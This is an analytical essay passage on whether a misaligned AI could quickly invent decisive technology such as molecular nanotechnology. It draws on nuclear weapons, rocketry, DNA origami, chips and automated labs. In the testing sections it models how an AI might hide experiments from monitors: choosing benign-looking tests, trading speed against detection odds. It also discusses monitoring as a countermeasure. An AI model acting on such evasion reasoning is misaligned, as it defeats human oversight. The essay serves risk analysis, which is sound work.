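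In 2025 a group led from the Weizmann Institute designed enzymes for the Kemp elimination, a test reaction that no natural enzyme is known to have evolved to catalyze. Their best design, made without the usual rounds of random mutation and selection in the laboratory, was about a hundred times more efficient than earlier computer designs. A further designed change made its efficiency comparable to that of natural enzymes. The reaction is easy, but the result shows that calculation alone can sometimes get an enzyme's function right as well as its shape.

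dankrad's distinction therefore still holds, but the gap is closing. It matters a great deal for one-shot design. Suppose a molecular machine needs ten different proteins, each of which has a 46% chance of doing its job. The chance that all ten work is about one in 2,400. If the AI orders 20 versions of each, and they fail independently, it is almost certain to receive a working version of all ten. But somebody would have to test them to find out which ones work, and then find out whether they work together. Sticking to a target is also a much easier job than assembling other molecules in a set order.

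### Getting from the first tools to the factory

Even a good supply of designed proteins would not give an AI a diamond factory. Drexler expects soft systems to lead eventually to hard ones. But Open Philanthropy reports that the physicist Richard Jones, who otherwise favours the soft route, doubted that anyone could make the transition. Proteins generally work in water, while the reactive carbon on CBN's tools lasts only in an extremely good vacuum. titotal also asks why a wobbly biological machine would hold a tool tip better than a computer-controlled microscope.

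A series of intermediate materials might help. Some organisms use proteins to build with silica and calcium carbonate, which are much easier to work with than diamond, though less stiff. Nobody has shown that such materials lead to machines that can handle reactive carbon. Each stage would involve new surfaces and new reactions, and the designer would rely on predictions about materials nobody had made yet.

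For molecular manufacturing, premise 4 is most defensible as a claim about the route to building the machines. The finished machines would mostly work by physics that people can model, and designs that allow for error would still have a large advantage, so the technology itself does not need poorly predicted physics. On the way to building them, however, an error can stop the work altogether instead of making the product a little worse. This risk depends on the route the designer takes, and one with well-separated reactions would need less luck.

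CBN's approach avoids proteins by using a large machine to build small structures directly, but it is extremely slow. The assembly arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms. If a microscope placed two atoms every minute, day and night, one arm would take nearly four years. CBN's present procedure is probably much slower, since it takes several images for each placement. The error rate would also have to be below about one in three million for an even chance of finishing the arm without a mistake. A hundred successes in a row wouldn't establish this, because they are still consistent with an error rate of up to 3%.

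Correcting mistakes would relax that requirement. Blue and colleagues have already done this in a simple case, using a second tool to pick up a silicon atom that an earlier step had left in the wrong place. Automation could help with speed. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. But even if microscopes worked faster, their number would not grow exponentially, because people would still have to build each one. Exponential growth could begin only once an arm could build another arm, and the largest structures so far have fewer than twenty added atoms.

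## What past inventions show

History offers some evidence on whether a designer can go straight from known physics to a decisive device. For any past invention, it matters how well people understood the physics beforehand, how much testing they needed, how new the design was, and whether the result was decisive. Six cases give quite different answers:

| Case | Physics understood beforehand? | Testing | New design? | Decisive? |
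|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb, 1945 | Yes, after several years of measurement | Every component, but no full test | Yes | Perhaps against Japan, but not against everyone |
| Plutonium bomb, 1945 | Less completely | One full test | Yes | The same |
| Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, 1954 | Only roughly | More than 40 earlier nuclear tests, none of this device | Partly | No |
| Orbital rocket, 1957 | The motion, but not the engines | Decades of it | Yes | No |
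| DNA origami, 2006 | Yes, from measurements | Very little | Yes | No |
| Computer chips, 2026 | Yes | Usually several manufactured versions | Partly | No single chip |

### The two atomic bombs of 1945

The closest thing to a successful one-shot design is the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, because nobody had ever exploded a bomb of that design. The plutonium design used on Nagasaki three days later had already had a full test, called Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July.

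The uranium bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. The plutonium bomb used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium, and this implosion was much harder to get right. Carr (2020), in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, quotes the director of the Trinity test, who wrote that nobody wanted the first trial to take place over enemy territory, where the Japanese might recover the plutonium if the bomb failed.

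The uranium bomb still needed a lot of testing. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed both bombs, says that its scientists rigorously tested every component. As a final check that the bomb would work, they also did experiments with an apparatus called the Dragon, which produced a very brief burst of the kind of reaction that powers the bomb. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023), engineers also ran many tests on bombs with most of their parts but no uranium.

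The mathematics behind the bomb depended on measured properties of uranium, so Carr's claim that its success was a mathematical certainty is too strong. Los Alamos had another reason to skip a full test, since one bomb needed all the purified uranium available. We also can't tell from a single success whether a design was certain to work or had a 70% chance.

Before those measurements, good physicists made large mistakes. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, at the end of 1938 while looking for something else. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain, correctly calculated that a bomb was possible. But they greatly underestimated how much uranium it would need, because nobody had yet measured how readily the kind used in a bomb splits.

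A mistake about plutonium had more serious consequences. Los Alamos originally planned a plutonium gun as well, and the first tiny samples, made in a particle accelerator, looked suitable. But only a reactor could practically make enough plutonium for a bomb, and when physicists measured reactor plutonium in 1944, they found that it gave off so many stray neutrons that the reaction in a gun would start too early. Within days of learning this, the laboratory shifted its effort to implosion. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of the problem a year earlier, but nobody knew how bad it would be until the plutonium was measured.

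The size of the plutonium explosion was hard to predict even with good measurements. Before the Trinity test, the physicists at Los Alamos bet on its size. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, guessed the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT, and Edward Teller guessed 45,000. The actual yield was about 21,000 tons.

The bombs could fall far short of their best possible performance and still be extraordinary weapons. The one that destroyed Hiroshima weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of around 15,000 tonnes of TNT, more than 3,000 times its own weight, even though less than 2% of its uranium fissioned. With a tenth of that yield, it would still have been hundreds of times more powerful than the same weight of ordinary explosives. In terms of the H/M test, H was large enough to allow for a very large M.

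The bomb is evidence against premise 4 of the exclusion argument, because a crude, conservative design gave an enormous advantage in a regime that nobody had used before. But it is also evidence for the sceptics' view on testing, because that regime became predictable only after several years of experiments.

The atomic bomb also shows that experience with an old technology can mislead experts about a new one. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes Admiral William Leahy, the most senior US military officer in 1945, as saying, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but those weapons all used chemical explosives.

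Designing the first atomic bombs was a small part of the work. Nielsen puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at more than $20 billion in 2023 money. More than 80% of this went to the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which produced the uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed. A perfect design on the first day would have saved some testing, but it would not have sped up the production of uranium.

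Japan announced its surrender six days after the atomic bombing of Nagasaki. Historians still argue about how much the atomic bombs contributed, since the Soviet Union declared war on Japan the same week as the bombings. American bombers could already destroy cities without atomic weapons, and their fire-bombing of Tokyo in March had killed about as many people as the Hiroshima bomb. A year after the war, the United States had fewer than ten atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The bombs may have been decisive against one enemy that was close to defeat, which is far less than prevailing over all opposition combined.

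### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Hiroshima, weapons designers had much more data, but they still badly underestimated the power of one bomb. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons. The planners had expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024), or 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020). Radioactive fallout forced more than 230 people to leave nearby islands and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

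The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. The bomb's new solid fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and in the popular story the designers expected one of them, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) gives a general version, in which scientists did not realise how much the fuel would add to the explosion.

Bates and Chadwick (2024) report in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the lithium-7 story is false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where both work, show that lithium-7 contributed little to the size of the explosion. They asked colleagues at Livermore, the other main US laboratory for designing nuclear weapons, to check this independently, and Livermore's programs gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick publish only the conclusion, so outsiders cannot check the details, but the agreement between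 two laboratories is good evidence.

The old story was believable because the calculations of the early 1950s treated lithium-7 very crudely. Between March and July 1954, Los Alamos's estimate of how often lithium-7 undergoes the relevant reaction rose more than sixfold. But a large error in one input need not cause a large error in the result. Bates and Chadwick suspect the problem lay in the equations describing how the bomb's materials respond to extreme heat and pressure, though they think nobody may ever fully understand what went wrong.

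This makes Castle Bravo a more worrying precedent than it is in the popular version, where the designers had forgotten one reaction and could add it and carry on. A plausible but mistaken explanation survived for decades inside the laboratory that built the bomb. An AI could make the same kind of mistake when working out why a prototype had failed, especially if it had only one failure to study.

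No single correction factor would have fixed the predictions either. Romeo, a later bomb in the same series, produced 11 megatons when its designers expected about 4. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that another, Koon, was a fizzle. It produced about a tenth of the expected megaton. Multiplying every prediction by 2.5 would have greatly improved the ones for Bravo and Romeo but made the one for Koon worse.

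Castle Bravo also shows that a design can need margins in both directions. Engineers usually guard against a device doing too little, and Bravo succeeded by that standard, but it caused harm by doing too much. An AI that wanted to defeat its opponents while keeping its own power stations and factories intact would need to be confident of a weapon's maximum effects as well as its minimum effects, so it would need a more accurate model.

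The hydrogen bomb did not settle the US rivalry with the Soviet Union. In April 1954 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff claimed only an "indeterminate advantage" in nuclear weapons technology. They opposed an agreement to pause testing because they thought the Soviet Union could break it and catch up. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb of the same general type in November 1955.

### Rockets

Rocketry is closer to what Drexler has in mind, since the basic theory came half a century before the first orbital rocket. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation for the speed that a rocket gains by burning its propellant:

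Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with all its propellant, and m₁ is its mass once the propellant is used up.

NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* gives figures for a rocket that burns hydrogen and oxygen. They correspond to an exhaust speed of about 3,430 metres per second and an orbital speed of about 7,620. The required mass ratio is therefore

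m₀/m₁ = e^(7,620/3,430) ≈ 9.2

At launch, about 89% of the rocket's weight has to be propellant, which leaves 11% for the tanks, engines, structure and payload. NASA rounds the ratio of launch weight to weight without propellant up to 10, and estimates that the payload is only about 1% of the launch weight.

This form of the equation leaves out air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb, which in practice raise the required speed to around 9,400 metres per second. The mass ratio then becomes 15.5, so everything except propellant has to fit into 6.5% of the launch mass. The 23% increase in required speed reduces that share by about 40%.

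Tsiolkovsky later proposed that a rocket drop its empty sections as it climbs. Each stage adds to the rocket's speed, so two stages with a mass ratio of 4 each reach the same speed as one stage with a ratio of 16. Engineers can reach a ratio of 4 without making the tanks dangerously thin. Staging is a good example of a new architecture making room for a safety margin.

But the equation does not predict whether an engine will burn steadily or a pump will survive. Engineers found that out mostly by firing engines and launching rockets. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, flew for two and a half seconds. The German V-2 failed twice before its first successful launch in October 1942, and Soviet engineers began their own programme by copying it.

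The Soviet R-7 rocket also failed at first. On its first flight in May 1957, a fire started in the tail soon after launch, and controlled flight ended after 98 seconds, according to RussianSpaceWeb. In June a second rocket failed to leave the ground in three attempts, and in July a third broke up in flight. After the May failure, Riabikov, Nedelin and colleagues (2010) wrote in an official document from the time that they had to interpret about 20 kilometres of film recording the rocket's behaviour before they could establish the cause. An R-7 flew its full distance in August, and another put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit on 4 October.

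Tsiolkovsky's theory correctly showed that orbit was possible, but nobody could have used it to predict that orbit was 54 years away. Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler* raises the same problem, arguing that the physical limits Drexler describes are consistent with technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia. It compares a sudden arrival of advanced nanotechnology to a helicopter carrying hikers to a distant valley. Proving that the technology is possible, like proving that the valley exists, does not show that there is a fast way to reach it.

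The engineering was also easier than the 54 years suggest. For most of the first three decades, no government paid for large rockets. The German army began serious work in 1932 and had a rocket that could reach the edge of space ten years later. So the history supports Hanson's point that we can infer little about how fast a technology will be developed from the fact that it is possible, but it doesn't support any particular slow rate. Epoch AI points out that the time depends on both how hard the technology is to develop and how capable the developers are.

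Hanson also quotes Drexler's claim that competitors in nuclear weapons, satellites, computer chips and stealth aircraft typically reached the same threshold years apart. The claim holds for the atomic bomb, where the gap was four years, but not for the first satellites. The United States launched one on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, even though another of its rockets had exploded on the launch pad in December.

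Drexler's main concern is that the same lead would matter more if production could grow very quickly. If robot factories doubled in number every five weeks, a four-month lead would give the leader roughly ten times as many factories as its rival. Sputnik gave the Soviet Union no such advantage, because having one satellite did not help it build the next much faster.

### DNA origami

The case that best fits Drexler's strategy is much smaller in scale. In 2006 Paul Rothemund, a researcher at the California Institute of Technology, published a method he called DNA origami, which folds DNA into almost any flat shape.

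A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, usually written A, T, C and G. Two strands stick together where their sequences match, with A opposite T and C opposite G. Rothemund took one long strand of about 7,000 units from a virus and designed more than 200 short ones. Each short strand matched separate stretches of the long strand, so when it attached, it pulled those stretches together like a staple. He mixed the strands in salty water, heated them, and let them cool for less than two hours. The shapes he made were about 100 nanometres across and included a star and a smiling face.

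Chemists had already measured how strongly matching DNA strands hold together and how tightly the double helix twists, so Rothemund could work with sequences of letters and ignore the electrons, much as a processor designer works with logic gates.

The design also tolerated errors. Rothemund's layout assumed that the helix makes one turn every 10.67 units, while the natural figure is about 10.5. The difference twists the shapes slightly, but they still form. He also added far more staples than the long strands could use, so he did not have to get the proportions exactly right.

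Some shapes still turned out much better than others. Most of the rectangles formed properly, for example, but only a minority of the squares did. This is not a serious problem in a test tube, because one batch contains billions of copies and a researcher can use the good ones, but the designer of a single large machine has no other copies to use.

DNA origami is evidence against premise 3. The chemist Ned Seeman had proposed building structures from DNA in 1982, and laboratories could order custom strands throughout the 1990s, but nobody discovered this simple, predictable method until 2006. It is not evidence against premise 4, since twenty years later people use DNA origami mainly for research. The shapes are soft and work best in salty water, and ordinary materials are far cheaper for most purposes.

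### Computer chips

Chip designers have some of the best models in engineering and strong reasons to get a design right, since manufacturing an advanced chip takes months and a new version can cost millions of dollars. Yet most chips need changes after the first version is made. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that the first version was a success, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical rate of about 30%, which had fallen to 24% in the survey before the 2024 one.

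The low success rate is better established than the decline. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) reports that the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the earlier figures are not directly comparable. Siemens EDA reports that the 2026 survey had 320 participants working on custom chips, and 5% of them is only 16 people. Participation was especially strong among people working on processors and AI chips, which are some of the most complicated chips.

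Many failures come from the way parts interact. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips in which every block is correct and the software runs in simulation, but the finished product fails under real operating conditions. If a chip has 100 important interactions and each has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 5%.

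These failures are weaker evidence of limits on physical prediction than the 5% figure suggests. One industry executive told Semiconductor Engineering that about 70% of the extra versions involve design errors that follow changes in the specification, often because somebody misunderstood it. An AI that made fewer of these mistakes could do much better with the same knowledge of physics.

Companies also choose how much risk to take. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four extra versions, since it can be worth manufacturing a chip before finding every fault. A team with only one chance would choose a simpler design, leave wider margins and spend longer checking it. Its success rate would probably be much higher than 5%, though its chip would be slower. The survey gives good reason to doubt that well-understood parts will automatically work together, but it does not measure how well such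 a conservative design would do.

### Inventions chosen with hindsight

Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that rapid invention is possible, say in online material for *If Anyone Builds It* that scientists have predicted many inventions decades or centuries before anyone could build them. They accept that a scientist in 1850 would have had a very hard time guessing many of the next century's inventions.

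The commenter who imagined 10,000 engineers thinking for a billion years also thought the team would have a good chance of designing nearly all modern inventions to work the first time. The team would have every book that existed in 1900, a huge amount of video of the world at that time, and the same 10^30 computer operations. Its designs would not have to copy the versions we know, and it could massively over-engineer them to allow for its mistakes.

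The head of the nanotechnology company called this selection bias as well as hindsight, because a list of modern inventions leaves out the ideas that failed. Nobody knows in advance whether molecular nanotechnology belongs on the list of successes. It might work if somebody built it but be impossible to build with today's tools, like some superheavy atoms or microscopic black holes. He does not believe it is impossible to build, but he thinks the commenter's argument does not rule that out.

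Even for inventions that did work, "nearly all" is an overestimate. The imaginary team could probably have designed an aeroplane, though. The standard published figure for air pressure on a wing was about 50% too high, and in 1901 the Wright brothers found that their glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. They built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings. The imaginary team would have no wind tunnel, but the equations of air flow dated from the 1840s, and 10^30 operations should be enough to find the mistake by simulation. The team could also compensate for the error with larger wings and a more powerful engine.

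A rocket is harder to over-engineer, because each extra kilogram of structure in the final stage reduces the payload by a kilogram. The team could compensate by adding stages and making the rocket much larger, but then more parts would have to work the first time.

The team probably could not have designed an atomic bomb in 1900. Scientists discovered radioactivity in 1896, so the team might have suspected that atoms contained a great deal of energy. But nobody discovered the neutron until 1932, and the books and videos of 1900 contained no measurements of how uranium responds to neutrons. Many theories of the nucleus would have fitted everything known at the time. The team could have come up with more of these theories by thinking longer, but it would have needed an experiment to choose between them.

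Selection bias is also a problem for the historical cases, since the bombs, the rockets and DNA origami all eventually worked. Math Blog's *Genius Breakthroughs and the Manhattan Project* argues that the atomic bomb was a fluke, especially the success of its first full trials, and that most later attempts to repeat the Manhattan Project failed. Its examples include the war on cancer, fusion reactors and artificial intelligence. Artificial intelligence has since progressed well, so some of these projects may just have needed more time.

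In 1950, both orbital flight and fusion power looked possible on known physics. Orbital flight took seven more years, but after seventy-six years no commercial power station runs on fusion, largely because hot gas in a magnetic field turned out to be much harder to control than the early designers expected. Someone who had only the equations in 1950 would have had little way of knowing which would come first.

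## How testing changes the argument

Nearly all the past inventions needed tests, but in very different amounts. Premise 1 of the exclusion argument is that rapid invention requires designs that work with little testing. Most engineers work somewhere between one-shot design and unlimited trial and error. They use predictable parts wherever they can and test the few parts they are unsure of.

Suppose a machine needs all of its 100 parts to work. Ninety-seven are standard parts, each with a 99.9% chance of working, and three are new, each with a 30% chance. If the chances are independent, the machine has about a 2.5% chance of working untested. If the designer tests and revises only the three new parts until they are as reliable as the others, the machine's chance of working rises to about 90%. This calculation leaves out faults in how the parts interact, which cause many chip failures, so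 a careful designer would also test the whole machine.

Engineers ration simulation in the same way. A commenter on *Contra EY*, a 2022 essay arguing that an AI would need a lot of trial and error to overpower people, says electronics engineers use quick, rough simulations while they are still changing a circuit. Before manufacture, they may run a slow, detailed simulation of the most critical part and trust the rough results for the rest.

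### Rounds and their length

How long testing takes depends mostly on how many tests have to happen one after another. In a round, the designer chooses some experiments, runs them, and learns from the results before choosing the next ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the same cycle in "self-driving" laboratories, where software picks each experiment and automated equipment carries it out. A simple model is:

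total time = number of successive rounds × length of a round

If a project needs 200 rounds of three days each, it takes 600 days. If it needs only 40, it takes 120 days.

Running tests in parallel saves time only if it reduces the number of successive rounds. Repeating one test thirty times on the same day gives a more reliable answer, but the designer still has to wait for that answer before asking the next question. Running thirty different tests may answer several questions in one round.

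Suppose a process has ten stages, and each has one setting, such as a temperature, with about a million possible values. A test shows only whether the value was too high or too low. Each stage works on the product of the previous one, so the designer has to find the settings in order. With one test per round, each round halves the range of possible values, and a stage takes 20 rounds. With 31 tests per round, at evenly spaced values, each round divides the range by 32, and a stage takes four rounds.

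| Tests per round | Rounds per stage | Rounds for ten stages | Time at three days per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 600 days | 200 |
| 31 | 4 | 40 | 120 days | 1,240 |
| 999 | 2 | 20 | 60 days | 19,980 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 10 | 30 days | about 10 million |

Going from 31 tests per round to 999 halves the time but takes 16 times as many tests overall. Running more tests in parallel can't bring the number of rounds below ten, because nobody can test the second stage until the first works.

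The length of a round varies even more than the number of rounds. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour and completed 288 rounds in a little over 24 hours, or about one every five minutes. An engineer quoted in *Contra EY* says that a new computer chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw materials to finished product. Forty rounds would take less than four hours with the dyes and nearly eleven years with the chips, even at 14 weeks each. An AI that thinks very fast, or runs many copies of itself, can shorten the planning in each round, but not the time a furnace or a cell culture needs.

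### Time, mistakes and discovery

titotal gives three consequences for an AI whose plan needs experiments: it takes longer, it makes more mistakes, and people are more likely to discover it.

Even a perfect reasoner gets some things wrong when the exact calculation takes too much computation and it has to approximate. Experiments catch many of these errors, but some of the errors cannot be undone. In one of titotal's examples, an AI spreads its weapons around the world, but a few go off early because of unforeseen chemistry in the atmosphere, and this warns everyone else.

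titotal considers discovery the most important of the three. An AI working in secret can gather resources and get help from people who don't know what they are helping with. Once people find out, they can cut off the electricity or bomb the data centres, and they can survive without computers while the AI can't. Calculation carries some risk of discovery too, since engineers might investigate a model that was slow because it spent half its computing time on proteins. titotal concludes that monitoring for experiments by AIs could be a crucial safety measure, especially if other AIs help with it.

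The rounds model suggests that monitors should look for both large numbers of tests and secret laboratories that stay open for a long time. Suppose each test has an independent 1% chance of alerting somebody. The one-at-a-time schedule in the table uses 200 tests, so the chance of discovery is about 87%. The schedule with 31 tests per round finishes in a fifth of the time, but it uses 1,240 tests and is almost certain to be noticed. An AI in hiding may therefore have to choose between a slow project and a faster one that is easier to notice. If the risk comes instead from keeping a secret laboratory open, at 1% per round, the faster schedule is safer, with a 33% chance of discovery.

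These figures assume that people would recognise a suspicious experiment. One reader of *Contra EY* imagined an AI choosing innocent-looking experiments that benefit humanity and also supply the data it wants. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a common format for recording what an automated laboratory's devices did and measured. Such a record would make it hard to hide an experiment, but the reason for it would be much easier to hide. In the discussion of *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, dankrad suggests a worldwide warning system that watches the technologies an AI would probably need for a takeover. Watching technologies is easier than judging motives, but it depends on guessing the right ones.

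### Getting more from each test

One reply to the sceptics is that a superintelligence would need far fewer tests than people do. A commenter who debated dankrad argues that humans depend on constant feedback from experiments because our reasoning is full of errors. A mind that made fewer errors could combine many weak pieces of evidence into a strong conclusion and check its theories against published results.

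Information theory shows how much this could help. Finding one value among a million takes about 20 bits of information, one bit being the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A test that shows only "too high" or "too low" gives at most one bit, however intelligent the person or machine reading it. But a measurement with 32 equally likely outcomes can give five bits, so four such measurements would be enough, even if done one at a time. That would reduce the 200 rounds to 40, with only 40 tests in total, which would also make the AI much harder to notice. But to get those five bits, the AI needs a theory for interpreting each outcome, and better reasoning is useful for that.

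An AI can also choose its experiments better. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) defines the best next experiment as the one with the highest expected benefit plus expected information, minus cost and risk. There is already some evidence that good choices reduce the number of rounds needed. The dye-mixing robot in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* matched its target in fewer rounds when a language model chose the mixtures than when a standard statistical method did, although the task was very simple and there were only a handful of trials.

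Another reply, from the same commenter, is that a plan can include experiments whose results the device uses to adjust itself, without sending data back to the AI. For example, the designer of an oven with a thermostat does not need to know how fast heat leaks through the door, because the oven measures its own temperature and adjusts the power. In the rounds model, this replaces rounds of several days with rounds of a few seconds.

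However, a device can correct itself only if its sensor and controls work the first time, its range of adjustment includes a setting that works, and a failed attempt doesn't wreck the device. An oven easily meets these requirements, but a molecular machine might not, because someone would first have to find molecules that sense and respond reliably.

### Whether the data exist

dankrad's main answer is still that the necessary data do not exist. Building a new kind of nanomachine would take precisely specified experiments, then prototypes, then detailed reports on how each prototype failed. dankrad thinks that only first-rate laboratories run by people could do this work at present. The shortage of measurements on mechanosynthesis supports this, as does the fact that the recent progress came from one company with an unusual microscope.

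The commenter compares this to someone in the 1500s insisting that we could never learn what the Sun is made of because nobody could go there and take a sample. Scientists later learned it from sunlight. The example shows that evidence can come from an unexpected place, but it also supports dankrad's side. Scientists could work out the Sun's composition from its light only after they had heated known elements in a laboratory, around 1860, and recorded the colours each one gave off. An AI might likewise learn more from existing data than anyone has so far, but somebody would still need to have made the measurements that explain the data.

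*Contra EY* makes the stronger claim that an AI would need at least 30 years to stop depending on human hands, because new technologies have usually taken about that long. The comparison is weak. It counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but nobody had discovered fission for the first 33. It also counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass-produced aeroplanes, although, as one reader pointed out, about 200,000 aeroplanes served in the First World War. Much of the delay came from waiting for other discoveries, money or customers. The essay's examples of fast projects are more useful. Moderna, for example, made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, because researchers had spent decades on the underlying method.

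### What automated laboratories have done

Recent experiments give a better idea of how long a round of testing takes when an AI chooses the tests. In one of the largest, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make protein more cheaply, using the extracted contents of bacteria instead of living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $422 per gram of a test protein, 40% below the previous best of $698.

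The project took six rounds and six months, with an average of nearly 5,000 different mixtures per round. The last three rounds took only two months. Most mixtures needed about 20 hours to react, so the reactions account for about five days of the six months. The rest went on preparation, waiting for machines, analysis and process improvements. At three days per round, the whole project would have taken less than three weeks. OpenAI concludes that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration", which fits these figures, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so.

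Besides loading the machines, people wrote the robots' instructions, improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and fixed chemical solutions that were clumping. After the third round they also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best recipe. Results improved sharply in the next round, but so many things had changed that nobody can tell how much each contributed. The standard procedure also used less extract and DNA than the earlier recipe, and by Smith and colleagues' figures these two ingredients account for more than 80% of the fall in cost per litre. The rest of the saving per gram came from cheaper chemicals and a higher yield.

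GPT-5's own contribution was still substantial. Before seeing the earlier paper, it proposed several of the inexpensive ingredients that had made that recipe work. Only two of its 480 plates of experiments had basic design faults. In one, a unit-conversion error meant that two sugars were the only ingredients added to each mixture.

The results did not carry over well to other conditions. The cheapest mixture made about 3 grams of protein per litre in small tubes filled by hand, but only 0.3 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached it there. When the team used another of its best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared in visible amounts. An AI can learn a lot about one process in six rounds of testing and still need more rounds for a closely related one.

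The best-known dispute is about A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. According to Chemistry World, its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days, at 21 experiments a day. That is about six experiments per compound attempted. Other chemists objected that some of the compounds were not new, and that the X-ray method used to identify them can make a mixture of two known crystals look like a new compound.

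In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accept part of this. They checked the X-ray results by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They removed one more compound because it had been included in the system's training data by mistake, and explained that "new" had meant new to the system, not necessarily to science. In *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, Dairaghi (2026) describes the correction as showing a 12% rate of misattribution. That is harsher than the correction, since an inconclusive result may still be right. Making 36 compounds in 17 days is still impressive, but the claim to have discovered them was much weaker than it first looked.

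Identification errors matter more when a machine chooses the next experiment. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that one false observation can distort later decisions, and that automated laboratories are still poor at recovering from faults. Sisson reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots can't always restart, and a graduate student may have to log in to fix the problem. People also decide what the laboratory should investigate.

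Other groups report large savings too. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a system that tested 30 catalysts in two hours and found a record-setting one in five weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks by ordinary methods. Nobody ran the 60-week search, and the system relied on advice from human experts. 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, reports that a team in China used AI to screen 2.4 million crystal structures with 28 hours of processor time and picked out 68,000 possible superconductors. The team has made four of them and confirmed that they superconduct. This is a good use of prediction to reduce testing, though four successes are little evidence about the remaining candidates.

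Two attempts to grow thin crystals show that first tries are still unreliable. At Duke University, an AI combined published recipes with details of the laboratory's own equipment, and its settings produced a semiconductor only a few atoms thick on the first run. 孙 (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, reports that students had expected months of trial and error, partly because published recipes often fail on different equipment. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), another AI tried to grow a well-ordered film of a common battery material and chose 600°C for its first attempt. The films showed almost no order from 250 to 630°C, then abruptly became ordered at 650°C. The failure at 600°C probably gave little hint of how close the AI was, so even a careful reasoner can learn little from some tests.

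### What is left of the exclusion argument

Suppose an AI has a year before its rivals or a government can respond effectively. It could complete more than 100,000 five-minute rounds, or about 120 three-day rounds, but only three 14-week rounds. Premise 1 is therefore close to true for chips and clearly false for dye mixtures. Rapid invention requires a design that the AI can reach in the number of successive rounds it has time for.

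Testing also weakens premise 2, because the AI does not need to start with materials whose behavior it can already predict. With a good laboratory, it could measure unfamiliar materials and correct its model as it went, which would remove much of the advantage of familiar ones.

The argument still applies to technologies that require slow rounds of testing, a long series of stages that each depend on the one before, or instruments that don't exist yet. Molecular manufacturing requires at least the last two. The automated laboratories are only modest evidence that an AI could overcome these problems, because they have mostly improved recipes for processes that people could already run on existing equipment. None of that work required inventing a new kind of machine and then using it to build the next one.

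If months of testing are allowed, the exclusion argument becomes an estimate of how long a technology would take to develop. It is still a good objection to a plan that goes from mail-order proteins to world domination in a few weeks, but it is much weaker when an AI's owners give it a well-equipped laboratory and a year or two to use it, because the AI would not need to hide its experiments. For this reason, dankrad considers giving an AI full physical capabilities very dangerous in itself, even for a good purpose.

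## How speed, numbers and coordination could matter without new technology

Even if the exclusion argument is correct and an AI cannot quickly get a decisive technology from designs it can predict, however good its laboratory, it might still overpower everyone else with existing technology. It could do this by thinking faster than its opponents, outnumbering them, or coordinating better than they do. The exclusion argument does not apply to this route to a decisive advantage.

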